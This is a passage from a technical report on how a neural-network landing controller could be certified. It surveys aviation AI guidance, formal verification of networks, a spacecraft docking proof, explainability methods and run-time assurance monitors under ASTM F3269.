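The process documents the chain from data to model, so an investigator who finds a bad command can look for the examples behind it. However, the process does not restore the link from a requirement to a weight. EASA apparently accepts this in its latest draft. According to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an anonymous blog's summary of the draft's opening chapters, EASA treats the stated operating conditions as a "proxy" for traceability. If the landing network gives a bad command at 70 metres per second, an investigator can confirm that the developers had planned for that speed, but that does not make the command right.

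The arithmetic in the previous section also limits the fourth step. Suppose the network gives the right command for all of a million test examples, drawn independently from the conditions of real landings. We can then say with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than about three commands in a million are wrong. The network issues about 800 commands per landing, so as many as one landing in 400 could still include a wrong command. Most isolated wrong commands would do no harm, but the test doesn't show which ones would. If the million examples came from only 1,250 recorded landings, they would be much weaker evidence, because readings a hundredth of a second apart are nearly identical.

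*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) concludes that statistical testing alone cannot meet EASA's objectives. Because of this limit, researchers have moved towards formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to cover whole ranges of inputs.

Scoring commands one at a time also does not test the control loop. A network that closely copies a good pilot on recorded flights may still drift into states the pilot always avoided, for which it has no examples. The developer therefore also needs tests in which the network itself flies.

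Developers must also choose their own methods. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, note that EASA sets objectives without specifying the tools or processes to meet them. Their own procedure covers only the early steps, mainly defining the operational design domain (ODD). When they tried it on a collision avoidance system that uses neural networks, it produced a more detailed ODD than earlier attempts at the same problem. The procedure addresses seven of EASA's objectives, which they acknowledge is not enough for a complete assurance case.

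EASA does not expect learning assurance to remove all doubt. Where developers cannot gain full insight into a model, EASA expects further safety measures, which it covers under separate risk mitigation objectives.

### The draft industry standard

ARP6983/ED-324 would turn much of this into a standard that US and European regulators could accept, as they do DO-178C. It treats one or more models, together with the processing of their inputs and outputs, as a single "machine learning constituent". Developers write requirements for the constituent, manage its data, design and verify the model, and then implement it under the existing software and hardware standards, which remain unchanged.

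The first issue of the standard covers only frozen models from supervised learning. According to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides from the committee, it also limits criticality to level C or below, so developers cannot use it if the safety assessment calls for level A or B. The committee says the limit guards against the uncertainties of a new technology.

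The slides also contain two positions that the committee doesn't reconcile. In one place, it treats a deployed model as ordinary software, either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. In another, it equates safety in machine learning with performance at set thresholds and the acceptance of some error. Both can hold if "correct" means "within the permitted error rate", but then somebody must decide which errors the aircraft can tolerate, and they can't determine that from an average error rate.

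The standard's publication has been delayed. The first SAE ballot ended in April 2025 and drew about 1,800 comments. In August 2025 the committee was aiming to publish in June 2026, but in late October 2026 its page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still listed the standard as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026. The committee has left reinforcement learning to a second issue of the standard. A separate report on where the standard falls short for reinforcement learning is due by 30 June 2027.

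The FAA has taken part in the discussions, but Bezzecchi and colleagues report that it objects to the emphasis on how developers build a model and would prefer to evaluate the finished product. It wants applicants to set requirements for six characteristics of the model: precision, behaviour, expected error, statistical confidence, sensitivity to input changes, and how completely the data cover the valid inputs. Data coverage is the hardest of these to specify for the landing network, because the data can only ever include a tiny fraction of the combinations of its ten inputs.

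### What the FAA has accepted and what it has published

The FAA's 2024 AI roadmap sets a strategy but contains no detailed certification rules. Applicants use existing methods where those work and negotiate the rest case by case, in documents called issue papers.

Collins Aerospace has been through the process with a compact network that recommends cruise altitudes to pilots and replaces an algorithm that needed much more computation. Collins described the network's design, operational design domain, training data, training procedure and test results, and the FAA approved an issue paper that sets out how this evidence can satisfy the rules. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works at Collins, call the project a valuable pathfinder.

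It is a precedent, but a distant one for a flight controller. The function is level D, so DO-178C's requirements for structural coverage and low-level tracing did not apply. The network also replaces a known algorithm that gives the correct output for any input, and a pilot can ignore a poor recommendation. The landing network has no such reference and moves the elevator directly.

Two research reports on future certification were published through the FAA in 2026. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) reviews existing verification methods and run-time assurance, and recommends new standards and certification processes specific to AI. Its research ended in September 2024, before much of the recent European activity.

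*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026) tackles the level that the draft industry standard leaves out. It uses Overarching Properties, an alternative to detailed lists of certification objectives. A developer argues for three properties:

- **Intent:** the defined behaviour is what people actually want from the system.
- **Correctness:** the system does what its definition says, under foreseeable operating conditions.
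- **Innocuity:** anything in the system that the definition does not call for has no unacceptable effect.

Innocuity is the most interesting of these for a network. Developers following DO-178C look for unrequested functions by tracing and coverage, neither of which works on weights. Under innocuity, a developer could leave an unrequested behaviour unexplained if evidence showed it could do no serious harm. In conventional software, an engineer can study the effects of the extra code directly, but a network's extra behaviour is spread across the same weights as its useful behaviour. The engineer would therefore have to show that none of the network's possible commands can endanger the aircraft. An external limit on the commands could support that claim, and ASTM F3269 is a standard for building one.

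The report applies the approach to a hypothetical system that aligns an aircraft with the runway, and gives example requirements that address unpredictable black-box components. It covers only networks trained by supervised learning, although its arguments may apply to other techniques, and it acknowledges that the approach needs further work. The approach widens the kinds of argument a level A applicant could make, but the applicant would still need evidence for each premise.

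### The European rules and EASA's AI levels

EASA classifies AI applications by how much of a task people hand over to the AI. This scale is separate from the design assurance levels. As EASA (2026) explained to Asia-Pacific regulators, Level 0 systems gather and analyse information without feeding into decisions. Level 1 systems assist a person, Level 2 systems can decide and act automatically under human oversight, and Level 3 systems may operate with little or no human intervention in real time. The landing network would probably be Level 2 with a pilot supervising it and Level 3 without one. Its failure could be catastrophic with or without a pilot, so a low AI level does not imply a low design assurance level.

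Europe is closer than the United States to having general rules. In November 2025 EASA published a formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, which sets out detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the European Union's AI Act. The trade site Unmanned Airspace reported that the proposal covers Levels 1 and 2 and systems built by supervised or unsupervised learning (which finds patterns in data without being given right answers), and that reinforcement learning will follow. According to Halldale, the proposal also limits how critical an AI system may be at first and rules out continuous learning in safety-related systems.

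The proposal is not yet law. Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet responded to them as of September, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). A second proposal, which will fit the general specifications into the rules for particular areas of aviation, was also still to come.

Until then, applicants rely on EASA's concept papers. The 2024 edition, Issue 02, covers Levels 1 and 2, and EASA describes it as a first set of usable objectives, not as definitive guidance. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will at first accept only supervised models trained before flight, and none at levels A or B. Developers also cannot claim a lower level merely because the network is part of a larger system.

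Proposed Issue 03, published in June 2026, extends the guidance to Level 3 and to reinforcement learning. EASA took comments on it until 12 August and will use it in later rulemaking. According to mefby, the paper may also allow a one-level reduction in assurance level for a system that demonstrably makes flying safer overall, but never where a failure would be among the most catastrophic. That exception seems to exclude the landing network.

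### What applies to reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning undermines learning assurance because it provides no correct answers to check the network against. It also has no fixed data set to inspect, since the states the network meets in training depend on how well it is flying at the time. Developers rely instead on the reward and the simulator, so they would need evidence that a high reward means safe flying and that the simulator matches the aircraft closely enough in the states that matter.

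Researchers have begun to work out what such a case would look like. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts AMLAS, a University of York method for building safety arguments about machine learning, and applies it to a wheeled vehicle that must reach a target without a collision. This example is easier than flight because a wheeled vehicle can usually stop when the safe action is unclear, which a jet on final approach cannot do.

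The table shows where a controller trained by reinforcement learning stood in late 2026, assuming that its weights are frozen before flight.

| Document | Status | Does it cover the controller? |
|---|---|---|
| ARP6983/ED-324, first issue | Draft, with publication targeted for 31 December 2026 | No: supervised models only, up to level C |
| NPA 2025-07 | Proposed rules, awaiting EASA's response to comments | No: supervised and unsupervised learning only |
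| EASA Concept Paper Issue 02 | Published guidance, not binding | No: it leaves reinforcement learning for later |
| EASA Concept Paper Proposed Issue 03 | Draft guidance; comments closed in August 2026 | Yes, but it is exploratory and not binding |
| FAA roadmap | Published strategy, with no detailed rules | Not excluded, but the applicant must negotiate the evidence |
| Overarching Properties report | Published research | No: supervised networks only, though the approach may adapt |

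A developer might try to bring the landing network under the rules for supervised learning by training a second network to copy it, using the first network's commands as the right answers. But learning assurance requires evidence that those answers are correct, and they come from a controller that nobody could approve. Such evidence is easier to get for the ACAS X networks that Julian examined, because they copy a table that engineers can check entry by entry. The landing network's copy would also still move the elevator at level A, which is higher than either the draft standard or EASA's initial policy allows.

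## Trying to verify or explain the network itself

The landing network has no accepted route to approval, but engineers can still study it, and they have good reasons to do so before adding an external mechanism. Such a mechanism can block a dangerous command, but it can't make the network land well, and it covers only the hazards its designers anticipated. *Bridging the Gap* (Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues, 2023) works out how a neural network with run-time assurance could meet US military airworthiness criteria, and acknowledges that its argument applies only to hazards that the enforced constraints rule out. If engineers find a fault in the network before flight, the developers can remove it.

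The landing network is also fairly small. It has 128 hidden units, less than half as many as the networks researchers were already verifying in 2017.

### How a verifier proves a property

A verifier is a program that takes a network, a range of inputs and a claim about the outputs, then looks for an input in that range that breaks the claim. If it can show that no such input exists, the claim holds for every input in the range, including those between test points. If it finds an input that breaks the claim, the engineer can run and examine that counterexample.

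The eight-number network is small enough to follow by hand. Suppose an engineer wants to check that D, the network's elevator command minus that of the hand-designed law u = 0.9e − 0.6q, stays between −0.8 and 0.8 degrees whenever the nose is 0 to 2 degrees below its target and rising at 0 to 1 degree per second.

The verifier starts with rough bounds. Let z₁ and z₂ be the sums that the two units compute before they replace negative values with zero. Over this range of inputs, z₁ lies between −0.4 and 1.7, and z₂ between −1.0 and 1.1. The network's command therefore lies between −1.21 and 2.55 degrees, while the law's lies between −0.6 and 1.8. Subtracting the law's range from the network's puts D between −3.01 and 3.15. These bounds are correct but too loose to be useful, because they compare the network's highest command with the law's lowest, and these occur in different states.

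Tighter bounds need to keep track of e and q. Either unit could be on or off in this range, so its output bends at zero, and the verifier encloses the bend between straight lines. For the first unit, the upper line joins the two ends of its range:

h₁ ≤ 0.81z₁ + 0.32

Together with h₂ ≥ 0, this gives

D ≤ 0.07e − 0.01q + 0.61

which is never more than 0.75. That proves the upper half of the claim. For the lower half, the best lines of this kind show only that D is at least −0.89, which isn't enough.

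The verifier now splits the problem into two cases. If the first unit is off, the nose must be rising fairly fast for its position, and the second unit is always on in those states. The network then reduces to a single formula, D = −0.24e − 0.39q − 0.22, whose lowest value is −0.73. If the first unit is on, z₂ can reach only 0.8 instead of 1.1, so the lines around the second unit fit more closely and again give a minimum of −0.73. Both cases satisfy the claim, so the proof is complete. If the engineer had claimed 0.7 degrees, the verifier could have returned e = 2 and q = 0 as a counterexample, where the network commands 2.55 degrees and the law commands 1.8.

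One split was enough here, but larger networks can need far more. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that the general problem is NP-complete, so every known method can be very slow in the worst case. Practical verifiers depend on good bounds to settle most units without splitting.

### ACAS Xu and Reluplex

Reluplex was the first verifier to handle networks large enough to matter in aviation. Earlier dedicated tools could manage perhaps 10 to 20 hidden units in a single layer. Katz and colleagues applied Reluplex to 45 prototype networks for ACAS Xu, the version of the ACAS X collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network had 300 hidden units in six layers. Together they took up less than 3 megabytes and replaced a table of more than 2 gigabytes.

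Each network receives the distance to an intruding aircraft, two angles and the two aircraft's speeds. It scores five possible advisories: clear of conflict, weak left turn, weak right turn, strong left turn and strong right turn. The system selects the advisory with the lowest score. There are 45 networks because each handles one combination of the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation.

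Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard way of solving sets of linear equations and inequalities. It lets a unit's output be temporarily inconsistent with its input, then repairs the mismatch. It splits the problem into separate cases for the unit being on or off only after repairing that unit five times. Katz and colleagues found that splitting on about a tenth of the units was often enough for the bounds to determine whether each of the others was on or off.

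They checked ten properties, some on many networks and some on only one, for 171 checks in all. Reluplex proved the property in 130 checks, found a counterexample in 36 and ran out of time in five. Eighty-four of the proofs showed that the networks never advise "clear of conflict" in specified encounters with an intruder directly ahead. Another property required a low score for "clear of conflict" when the intruder is distant and much slower. Reluplex proved it for 41 networks, taking nearly three hours per network on average.

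Of the 36 counterexamples, 35 concerned the single property that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst-scored advisory when the intruder is far away and slow. The developers later decided that violating this property was acceptable, because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory. The error was therefore in the property. A verifier can show that a network violates a property, but someone who understands the aircraft has to decide which of the two to change.

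### What verifiers could handle by 2026

Researchers compare verifiers every year in VNN-COMP, a competition that runs them on hardware of equal cost. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) covers eight teams and 25 sets of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) covers 13 tools and 30 sets.

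ACAS Xu is now one of the easier sets. It has 186 checks with a limit of 116 seconds each, and three tools settled every one, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. One of them, PyRAT, took less than three seconds on each of the first 45. The table shows how the best tool did on this and several other sets.

| Problem set | Parameters in each network | Checks | Settled by the best tool |
|---|---|---|---|
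| Stability of a simulated drone | 275 | 80 | 80 |
| ACAS Xu advisories | 13,000 | 186 | 186 |
| Remaining life of aircraft components | 60,000 to 262,000 | 62 | 62 |
| CIFAR-100 image recognition | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 160 |
| TinyImageNet image recognition | 3.6 million | 200 | 178 |
| VGG16 image recognition | 138 million | 18 | 18 |

Network size alone doesn't determine how hard a check is. The best tool handled the largest network in the table without trouble, partly because some of that network's checks alter only a few pixels of an image, so most units stay on or stay off. But the best tool settled only 38 of 60 checks in a set whose author had deliberately included hard cases.

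The landing network has 5,059 parameters, fewer than an ACAS Xu network, so a verifier could probably determine whether it ever commands more than, say, 5 degrees of nose-down elevator on approach. Its ten inputs complicate this, because verifiers often divide the input range into smaller boxes. Halving the range of each input gives 32 boxes for ACAS Xu, which has five inputs, and 1,024 for the landing network.

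As a pilot would expect, lowering the nose further below its target never reduces the nose-up command in the eight-number network. Properties of this general kind, called monotonicity, can be false in other networks even though they seem natural. The 2026 competition included 50 new monotonicity checks on ACAS Xu networks, and four tools found a counterexample to every one.

The verifiers also make mistakes. Ladner and colleagues found that NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner, α,β-CROWN, gave one wrong answer, in a set designed to contain hard-to-find counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, received no penalties, although its developers had built it in two months with an AI coding agent.

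A proof is harder to check than a counterexample, which an engineer can check by running the network. Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but an onboard computer rounds its results, so a property proved with only a tiny margin may fail in the aircraft. Engineers can allow for this by proving a slightly stronger property than they need. The competition's organisers also hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check, which would remove most of the need to trust the verifier.

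### From the network to the flight

All these proofs concern what the network outputs for a given input, and a network can satisfy every one of them and still crash the aircraft. For example, a controller might command u = 1.2e, which is close to what the eight-number network does when only its first unit is on and the pitch rate is zero. In a crude model where each degree of elevator removes half a degree of pitch error before the next command, the error shrinks to 0.4 times its size at every step. At double the airspeed, the elevator has roughly four times the effect, so each degree removes two degrees of error. The error then changes sign and grows by 40 per cent at every step, even though the controller and everything proved about it are unchanged.

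Similarly, a collision avoidance network might give a defensible advisory at every moment but alternate between left and right, so the aircraft flies nearly straight ahead. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, argue more generally that a verified property of a model gives practical assurance only when engineers connect it to the requirements of the whole system.

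Closed-loop reachability analyses the aircraft and the controller together. The engineer starts with a set of possible states, such as all the speeds and attitudes allowed at a height of 30 metres. A verifier bounds the commands the network could give in those states, and a model of the aircraft turns them into a set of possible next states. The process repeats until touchdown. If none of the sets contains a dangerous state, no landing that starts in the first set can reach one, provided the model is right.

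Each set has to be slightly too large, because the software encloses the true set in a simple shape it can compute with. If this added 1 per cent to the width at each of the landing's 800 steps, the final set would be nearly 2,900 times as wide as the first. A stable aircraft draws nearby states together, which can cancel much of this growth, but the calculation still requires a lot of computing power.

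Baheri, Ren and colleagues (2022), in *A Verification Framework for Certifying Learning-Based Safety-Critical Aviation Systems*, put the typical range of such predictions at 5 to 20 seconds, which would be long enough for the landing. They consider the calculation too slow to run in flight, so they propose doing it beforehand and storing the results in tables. But their predictions assume that the current command continues or that control stops, and they leave the network's own reactions to later work.

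### A spacecraft docking controller

The most complete aerospace result concerns a small spacecraft, the deputy, that must dock with another, the chief. Mandal, Amir and colleagues studied a two-dimensional version in *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers* (2024). The state consists of two positions and two velocities, and a network trained by reinforcement learning commands the thrust in each direction. The deputy must eventually reach the docking region while keeping its speed below a limit that falls as it gets closer.

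Several forms of reachability analysis failed on this problem. Working forwards, the team could not find a series of sets that ended inside the docking region. They also divided the states into cells and checked which cells the deputy could move between, but they kept finding loops of cells, even when they made the cells smaller. With a loop present, they could not rule out that the deputy circles forever, even if no real trajectory follows the loop.

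Mandal and colleagues then tried to prove a simpler property, that from any state, either the deputy's distance from the chief or its speed falls by at least a fixed amount within some number of steps k. Since speed can't fall below zero, the deputy would eventually have to move closer. They measured distance and speed by adding the absolute values of the two components, which is easier for verifiers to handle than the usual square root.

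Their first network had two hidden layers of 256 units, and it often failed. In one counterexample the deputy moved steadily away for many steps before it turned back. The team therefore redesigned the controller so that they could verify it:

- They cut each hidden layer to 20 units and used ReLUs.
- They rewarded the network for reducing the same measure of distance that the proof used.
- They removed speed and the speed limit from its inputs.
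- They started training runs within 5 metres of the chief instead of 150.

For the new network, they checked positions up to 25 metres from the chief in each direction and velocities up to 0.2 metres per second. They ended up with 71 regions and proved the property in all of them, with k between 1 and 12. The proof took less than two seconds for the median region and about 72 minutes for the slowest. Regions near the chief were the hardest.

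This does not prove that the deputy docks. It might start to approach, then stop or turn away. Ruling that out requires a second property, which the team left for later. The argument also holds only if the deputy stays within the range of states that the proofs cover.

### Learned certificates

The same group obtained a stronger result with a certificate, a function V that gives every state a number. A Lyapunov function is a certificate that works like stored energy: it keeps falling until the system reaches its goal. A barrier function stays below some threshold, and every unsafe state lies above it. The docking certificate combines the two. For fixed numbers α > β ≥ γ and ε > 0, it must satisfy these conditions:

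- V is at most β in every starting state.
- V is at least α in every unsafe state.
- V is never below γ.
- Whenever V is at most β and the deputy has not reached the goal, one control step lowers V by at least ε.

If V starts at or below β, it can only decrease, so the deputy never reaches an unsafe state. V also can't fall below γ, so the deputy must reach the goal within (β − γ)/ε steps. With β = 1, γ = 0 and ε = 0.01, that is at most 100 steps.

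The verifier therefore has to examine only one step from every relevant state, instead of whole flights, so the sets no longer grow over hundreds of steps. Finding a suitable V is hard, so the team trained a second network to serve as V alongside the controller. The verifier searched for states that broke the conditions, the team added them to the training data, and they repeated this until none remained. The proof depends only on whether the conditions hold, so V can be a neural network whose weights nobody can read.

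Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues (2025), in *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program*, describe the outcome as proof that the deputy will eventually dock from anywhere in a bounded region, and never above a safe speed. They call it state of the art but also say it shows the limits of current methods, which work only for systems with few inputs and outputs and relatively simple dynamics.

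The docking proof uses simplified equations of orbital motion, and it assumes that the controller knows the deputy's state and that the thrusters deliver what the network commands. Those limits matter for the landing network, because an aircraft near the ground faces gusts, sensor errors and delays. An engineer can account for gusts by requiring V to fall for every gust up to a stated strength, but each such requirement makes a certificate harder to find. The drone stability problems in the 2026 competition also use an approximate model, a small neural network in place of the drone's equations, so the 68 proofs that the two best tools found apply to that model and not directly to a real drone.

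### Explanations for developers and for pilots

An explanation usually gives less assurance than a proof, and its value depends on who needs it. EASA's concept paper distinguishes development and post-operational explainability, which is for the people who build, approve or investigate a system, from operational explainability, which is for the people who use it in flight and need information they can act on in time.

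An investigator and a pilot need very different explanations of the landing network. An investigator might spend weeks on a single bad command. A pilot on final approach has only seconds, so reasons for individual commands would be no help, but a warning that the aircraft has left the conditions the network was trained for could help a lot.

Hobbs and colleagues designed a prototype display of the second kind for satellite operators. It shows the paths that different trained controllers are likely to take, and a timeline of when and why the run-time assurance system intervened. The timeline explains the safety mechanism, which follows rules that engineers wrote, rather than the network's reasoning. That is probably the more dependable choice, but the team has not yet tested whether the display helps operators trust the system to the right degree.

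Developers often start with saliency methods, which estimate how much each input influences the output. The simplest uses the slope of the output with respect to each input. In the eight-number network at e = 2 and q = 1, the slopes are 1.2 for pitch error and −0.75 for pitch rate, so pitch error seems to matter more. When q rises to 2, the second unit switches on and the slopes become 1.86 and −1.74, so the two inputs seem to matter almost equally. When the nose is 2 degrees too high and falling at 2 degrees per second, both slopes are zero, so neither input seems to matter, but a large enough change in either would switch a unit on.

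Saliency is most popular for networks that use a camera, where it produces a heat map over the picture. If the map for a landing network highlights the grass beside the runway, the network may be judging height from the grass. Developers can test this hypothesis by changing the grass in simulated pictures and seeing how the network's command responds. They should also test the saliency method by scrambling the network's weights and drawing the map again. If the map hardly changes, it was mostly showing features of the picture. Saliency can therefore suggest hypotheses for debugging, but a reassuring map is not evidence that the network is safe.

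### Distilling a policy into something readable

Developers can also copy the network into a form that people can read, such as a decision tree. They record the network's command in many states, then fit a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the pitch error is above 1 degree or whether the nose is rising faster than half a degree per second. Each route through the tree ends in a command or a short formula. To keep the copy from drifting into unfamiliar states, they can fly it in a simulator, record what the network would have commanded in the states the copy reached, and fit the tree again.

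If the network remains the controller, the tree is only a hypothesis about how the network behaves. A tree that matches the network 99 per cent of the time still differs on about eight commands in each landing, with no guarantee that those differences are harmless. If the tree replaces the network as the controller, its agreement with the network hardly matters, because engineers can read the tree, trace its branches to requirements and verify it directly. This makes it much closer to a white box.

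A readable tree may control the aircraft less well than the network it copies. If the tree ends in fixed commands, the elevator jumps whenever the aircraft crosses a threshold. Trees also grow quickly, and one that tests each of ten inputs once can have up to 1,024 endings. Developers can instead build the controller in a readable form from the start, without copying a network. Hobbs and colleagues mention a comparison, for the docking problem, of reinforcement learning with fuzzy control, which uses graded if-then rules.

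A readable copy of a network can support guarantees about the network's behavior if a verifier proves how far the two can differ. The 2026 competition included a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway using camera images. Its developers approximated it with a set of linear models, each valid in its own region, and the verifiers had to show that the network's command always stayed within a stated margin of the relevant model. The margin held in 59 of 60 checks and failed in one, and nine tools settled all 60.

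Where the check holds, an engineer can analyse the simple model and treat the margin like the bounded learned correction in a grey-box design. The taxiing guarantee, however, covers only camera images that a second neural network can generate from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that stand for changes in the surroundings. Those images may not include rain on the lens or an unfamiliar runway.

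### When inside evidence can reduce the external bound

Rowanhill and colleagues set out how evidence about the controller and an external bound can substitute for each other. Without run-time assurance, the argument is

controller properties + vehicle properties → safe flight

and with it, the argument becomes

simpler controller properties + RTA properties + simpler vehicle properties → safe flight

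Proving more about the controller reduces what the external mechanism has to do. Suppose the elevator can move 20 degrees nose-down, but a verifier has proved that the landing network never commands more than 5. If the mechanism takes a tenth of a second to react, the worst pitch disturbance in that time is about a quarter of what it would be without the proof. The mechanism can then let the aircraft get closer to danger before intervening, so it will interrupt fewer good landings. For this purpose, the proof should cover every input the network could receive, including meaningless readings from a broken sensor.

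Leaving out the external mechanism altogether would take much more:

- The proof covers the network and aircraft together, over the whole operational design domain, with stated limits on gusts, sensor errors and delays.
- The proved properties rule out every serious hazard the controller could cause, and the engineers have good reason to think the list is complete.
- The proof applies to the frozen network as the onboard computer runs it, rounding included, and a separate program can check it.
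- Other equipment catches computer faults, since a single corrupted weight makes the proof irrelevant.
- Something on the aircraft detects when the flight leaves the conditions that the proof assumes, and there is a safe way to continue.

The last two conditions still require external protection, though in another form. Even with a perfect proof about the landing network, the aircraft would need a device that detects gusts stronger than the proof allows. Verification can therefore make external protection simpler and less intrusive, but it is unlikely to replace it at level A. In 2023 Rowanhill and colleagues judged direct verification of neural controllers immature and saw a need for another approach in the near term. Verifiers have improved since then, but the docking controller, which comes closest to meeting these conditions, has four state variables and operates without wind.

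## Deciding whether an external bound is needed and what must be certified

Nobody has proved that the aircraft is safe when the landing network controls it. The engineer's safety argument therefore can't assume the network's next command will be sensible, even though its weights are frozen. The argument has to hold for every command the network could issue.

### An argument that leaves the controller out

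Engineers could calculate the docking spacecraft controller's command in any state, so they only had to consider the paths those commands produce. With an unpredictable controller, they have to consider every command the actuators can carry out, at every moment. No unprotected aircraft can pass that test, because if the network holds the elevator fully nose-down at 30 metres, the jet will crash however reliable its other equipment is. A proof is possible only if assured equipment between the network and the elevator can stop such commands.

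Suppose engineers have built a simple recovery controller and worked out the states from which it can keep the aircraft safe. If we call these the recoverable states, the proof has four steps:

1. The aircraft is in a recoverable state when the network takes control.
2. At each check, the monitor calculates every state the aircraft could reach before the next check if the network stays in control.
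3. If all of those states are recoverable, the network keeps control. Otherwise the recovery controller takes over.
4. Either way, the aircraft is still in a recoverable state at the next check, so the reasoning repeats from step 2.

None of these steps uses the network's weights, so the conclusion holds equally for a well-trained network, a badly trained one and a random number generator.

This generality makes the monitor trigger early. Suppose full elevator changes the pitch rate by 20 degrees per second every second, and the recovery controller needs 0.2 seconds to take effect. A monitor that watches only the aircraft's motion has to allow for the network adding 4 degrees per second of nose-down rotation in that time. If the recovery controller can handle 6 degrees per second, the monitor must trigger at 2. The recovery controller may then take over in gusts that the network would have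 handled well.

The argument no longer needs trust in the network, but it needs evidence for several other premises:

- The model of the aircraft is accurate enough to bound where a command could take it.
- The monitor knows the aircraft's state accurately enough, and soon enough.
- The recovery controller works from every state that engineers have called recoverable.
- The network has no other path to the elevator.
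- No single fault can both corrupt the network's commands and disable the monitor.
- The definition of "safe" covers every serious hazard the network could cause.

A proof about the network and aircraft together also needs an accurate aircraft model, but here the model may have to cover more violent motion. No sensible controller would swing the elevator from fully up to fully down near the ground, so flight tests may never have measured how the aircraft responds.

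An aircraft with such a dependable recovery controller may still need the network, because the recovery controller usually has an easier task. For example, it might only have to climb away from the runway, while the network has to land smoothly in a gusty crosswind. If the recovery controller could land just as well, the network would add complexity for no benefit.

### When EASA expects extra protection

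In its *Concept Paper* (Issue 02, 2024), EASA accepts that developers may not always be able to open the "AI black box" far enough, and that meeting every objective for explainability and learning assurance may be impractical for some applications. EASA calls extra protection against the remaining risk "safety risk mitigation". It also wants precautions because aviation has little service experience with AI. The paper isn't binding, but by 2023 EASA was applying its first two concept papers to certification projects through special conditions.

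Under SRM-01, an objective in EASA's framework, applicants first plan their work on the rest of the framework, then determine whether they have covered explainability and learning assurance well enough or need a dedicated layer of protection. The table applies EASA's five considerations to the landing network.

| Consideration | Landing network |
|---|---|
| Coverage of explainability | Poor: engineers cannot read reasons for its commands from the weights |
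| Coverage of learning assurance | Poor: reinforcement learning supplies no correct answers to check against |
| Relevant service experience | None |
| AI level (a higher level makes mitigation more likely to be necessary) | Probably 2 with a supervising pilot, 3 without |
| Criticality (likewise) | The highest, since a failure could be catastrophic |

All five point towards mitigation here. EASA gives no numerical threshold, so a less extreme case would require judgement. It does want applicants to revisit any purely qualitative analysis and to match the protection to the remaining risks and unknowns.

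A companion objective, SRM-02, requires applicants to put the protection in place. EASA suggests monitoring the AI's output and, if necessary, disabling the AI system and switching to a traditional backup. It also suggests letting users turn the function off, where relevant, so that wrong outputs don't distract them. Applicants must include the protection in their safety assessment, which may require it to be independent of the AI.

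EASA describes the purpose of mitigation as making unintended or unexplainable outputs as unlikely as practicable. Strictly speaking, a monitor doesn't make the network less likely to issue bad commands, but it reduces how many of them reach the elevator.

Mitigation can make up only for gaps in explainability and learning assurance, not for gaps in the safety assessment, information security or ethics objectives. For the safety assessment, this is because engineers can design a monitor only for hazards they have identified, as the proof above shows.

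EASA appears to keep safety risk mitigation in its newer drafts, though perhaps in a different form. Halldale lists it among the elements of the 2025 rule proposal, NPA 2025-07. According to mefby, it is still one of four building blocks in Proposed Issue 03, where it is meant to manage advanced automation with little or no direct human oversight. That sounds narrower than filling gaps in explainability and learning assurance at any AI level. EASA doesn't include mitigation among the themes it listed for Asia-Pacific regulators in September 2026. These accounts don't establish whether SRM-01, SRM-02 and the limit on them remain, so an applicant would have to check the drafts' exact wording.

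### The components of ASTM F3269

EASA leaves the design of the protection largely to the applicant. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), known as F3269-21, gives more detail. ASTM wrote it for uncrewed aircraft but says it may also suit parts of crewed aircraft. ASTM still listed this edition as active in 2026.

The standard calls the primary controller the "complex function". The term covers any hardware or software that lacks evidence from accepted design assurance, even a simple off-the-shelf part. It can also cover a pilot, since ASTM regards a licence as a form of pedigree that doesn't fully address the ways a person can fail.

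Four kinds of assured component surround the complex function:

- The **input manager** checks incoming data before the other components use it.
- The **safety monitor** watches the complex function's output, the aircraft's behaviour or both, and selects the source of the commands.
- The **RTA switch** connects exactly one source of commands to the aircraft at a time, and accepts instructions only from the monitor.
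- One or more **recovery functions**, the standard's name for recovery controllers, keep the aircraft safe after the monitor triggers.

Data count as assured only if there is enough evidence of their quality. A reading from a certified airspeed sensor might qualify, while a camera's estimate of the distance to the runway might not. The monitor and recovery functions can't use unassured data directly. The input manager first rejects, corrects or flags impossible values, such as a compass heading of 400 degrees. It then checks whether independent measurements agree with known models of behaviour. For example, if the measured height drops by 30 metres while the vertical speed stays at zero, at least one reading is wrong. The network's commands also go through the input manager when the monitor examines them directly.

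The designer sets two limits. The aircraft must never cross the "predefined bounds", and the monitor acts at a "trigger threshold" inside them. In the pitch-rate example, the bound would be 6 degrees per second and the threshold 2. Once the monitor triggers, the recovery function may bring the aircraft back inside the threshold, where the network can resume control, or it may hold the aircraft safely between the two limits. If the aircraft crosses the predefined bounds, the RTA system has failed. The gap between the limits must be wide enough to allow for every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery. The designer must also prevent harmful jolts when control switches between the network and the recovery function, and should avoid frequent switching.

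The RTA components have to meet the assurance level that the function they bound would otherwise require. For example, if a complex function needs level A, all of its RTA components would also need level A, according to Nagarajan and colleagues, who worked on the standard.

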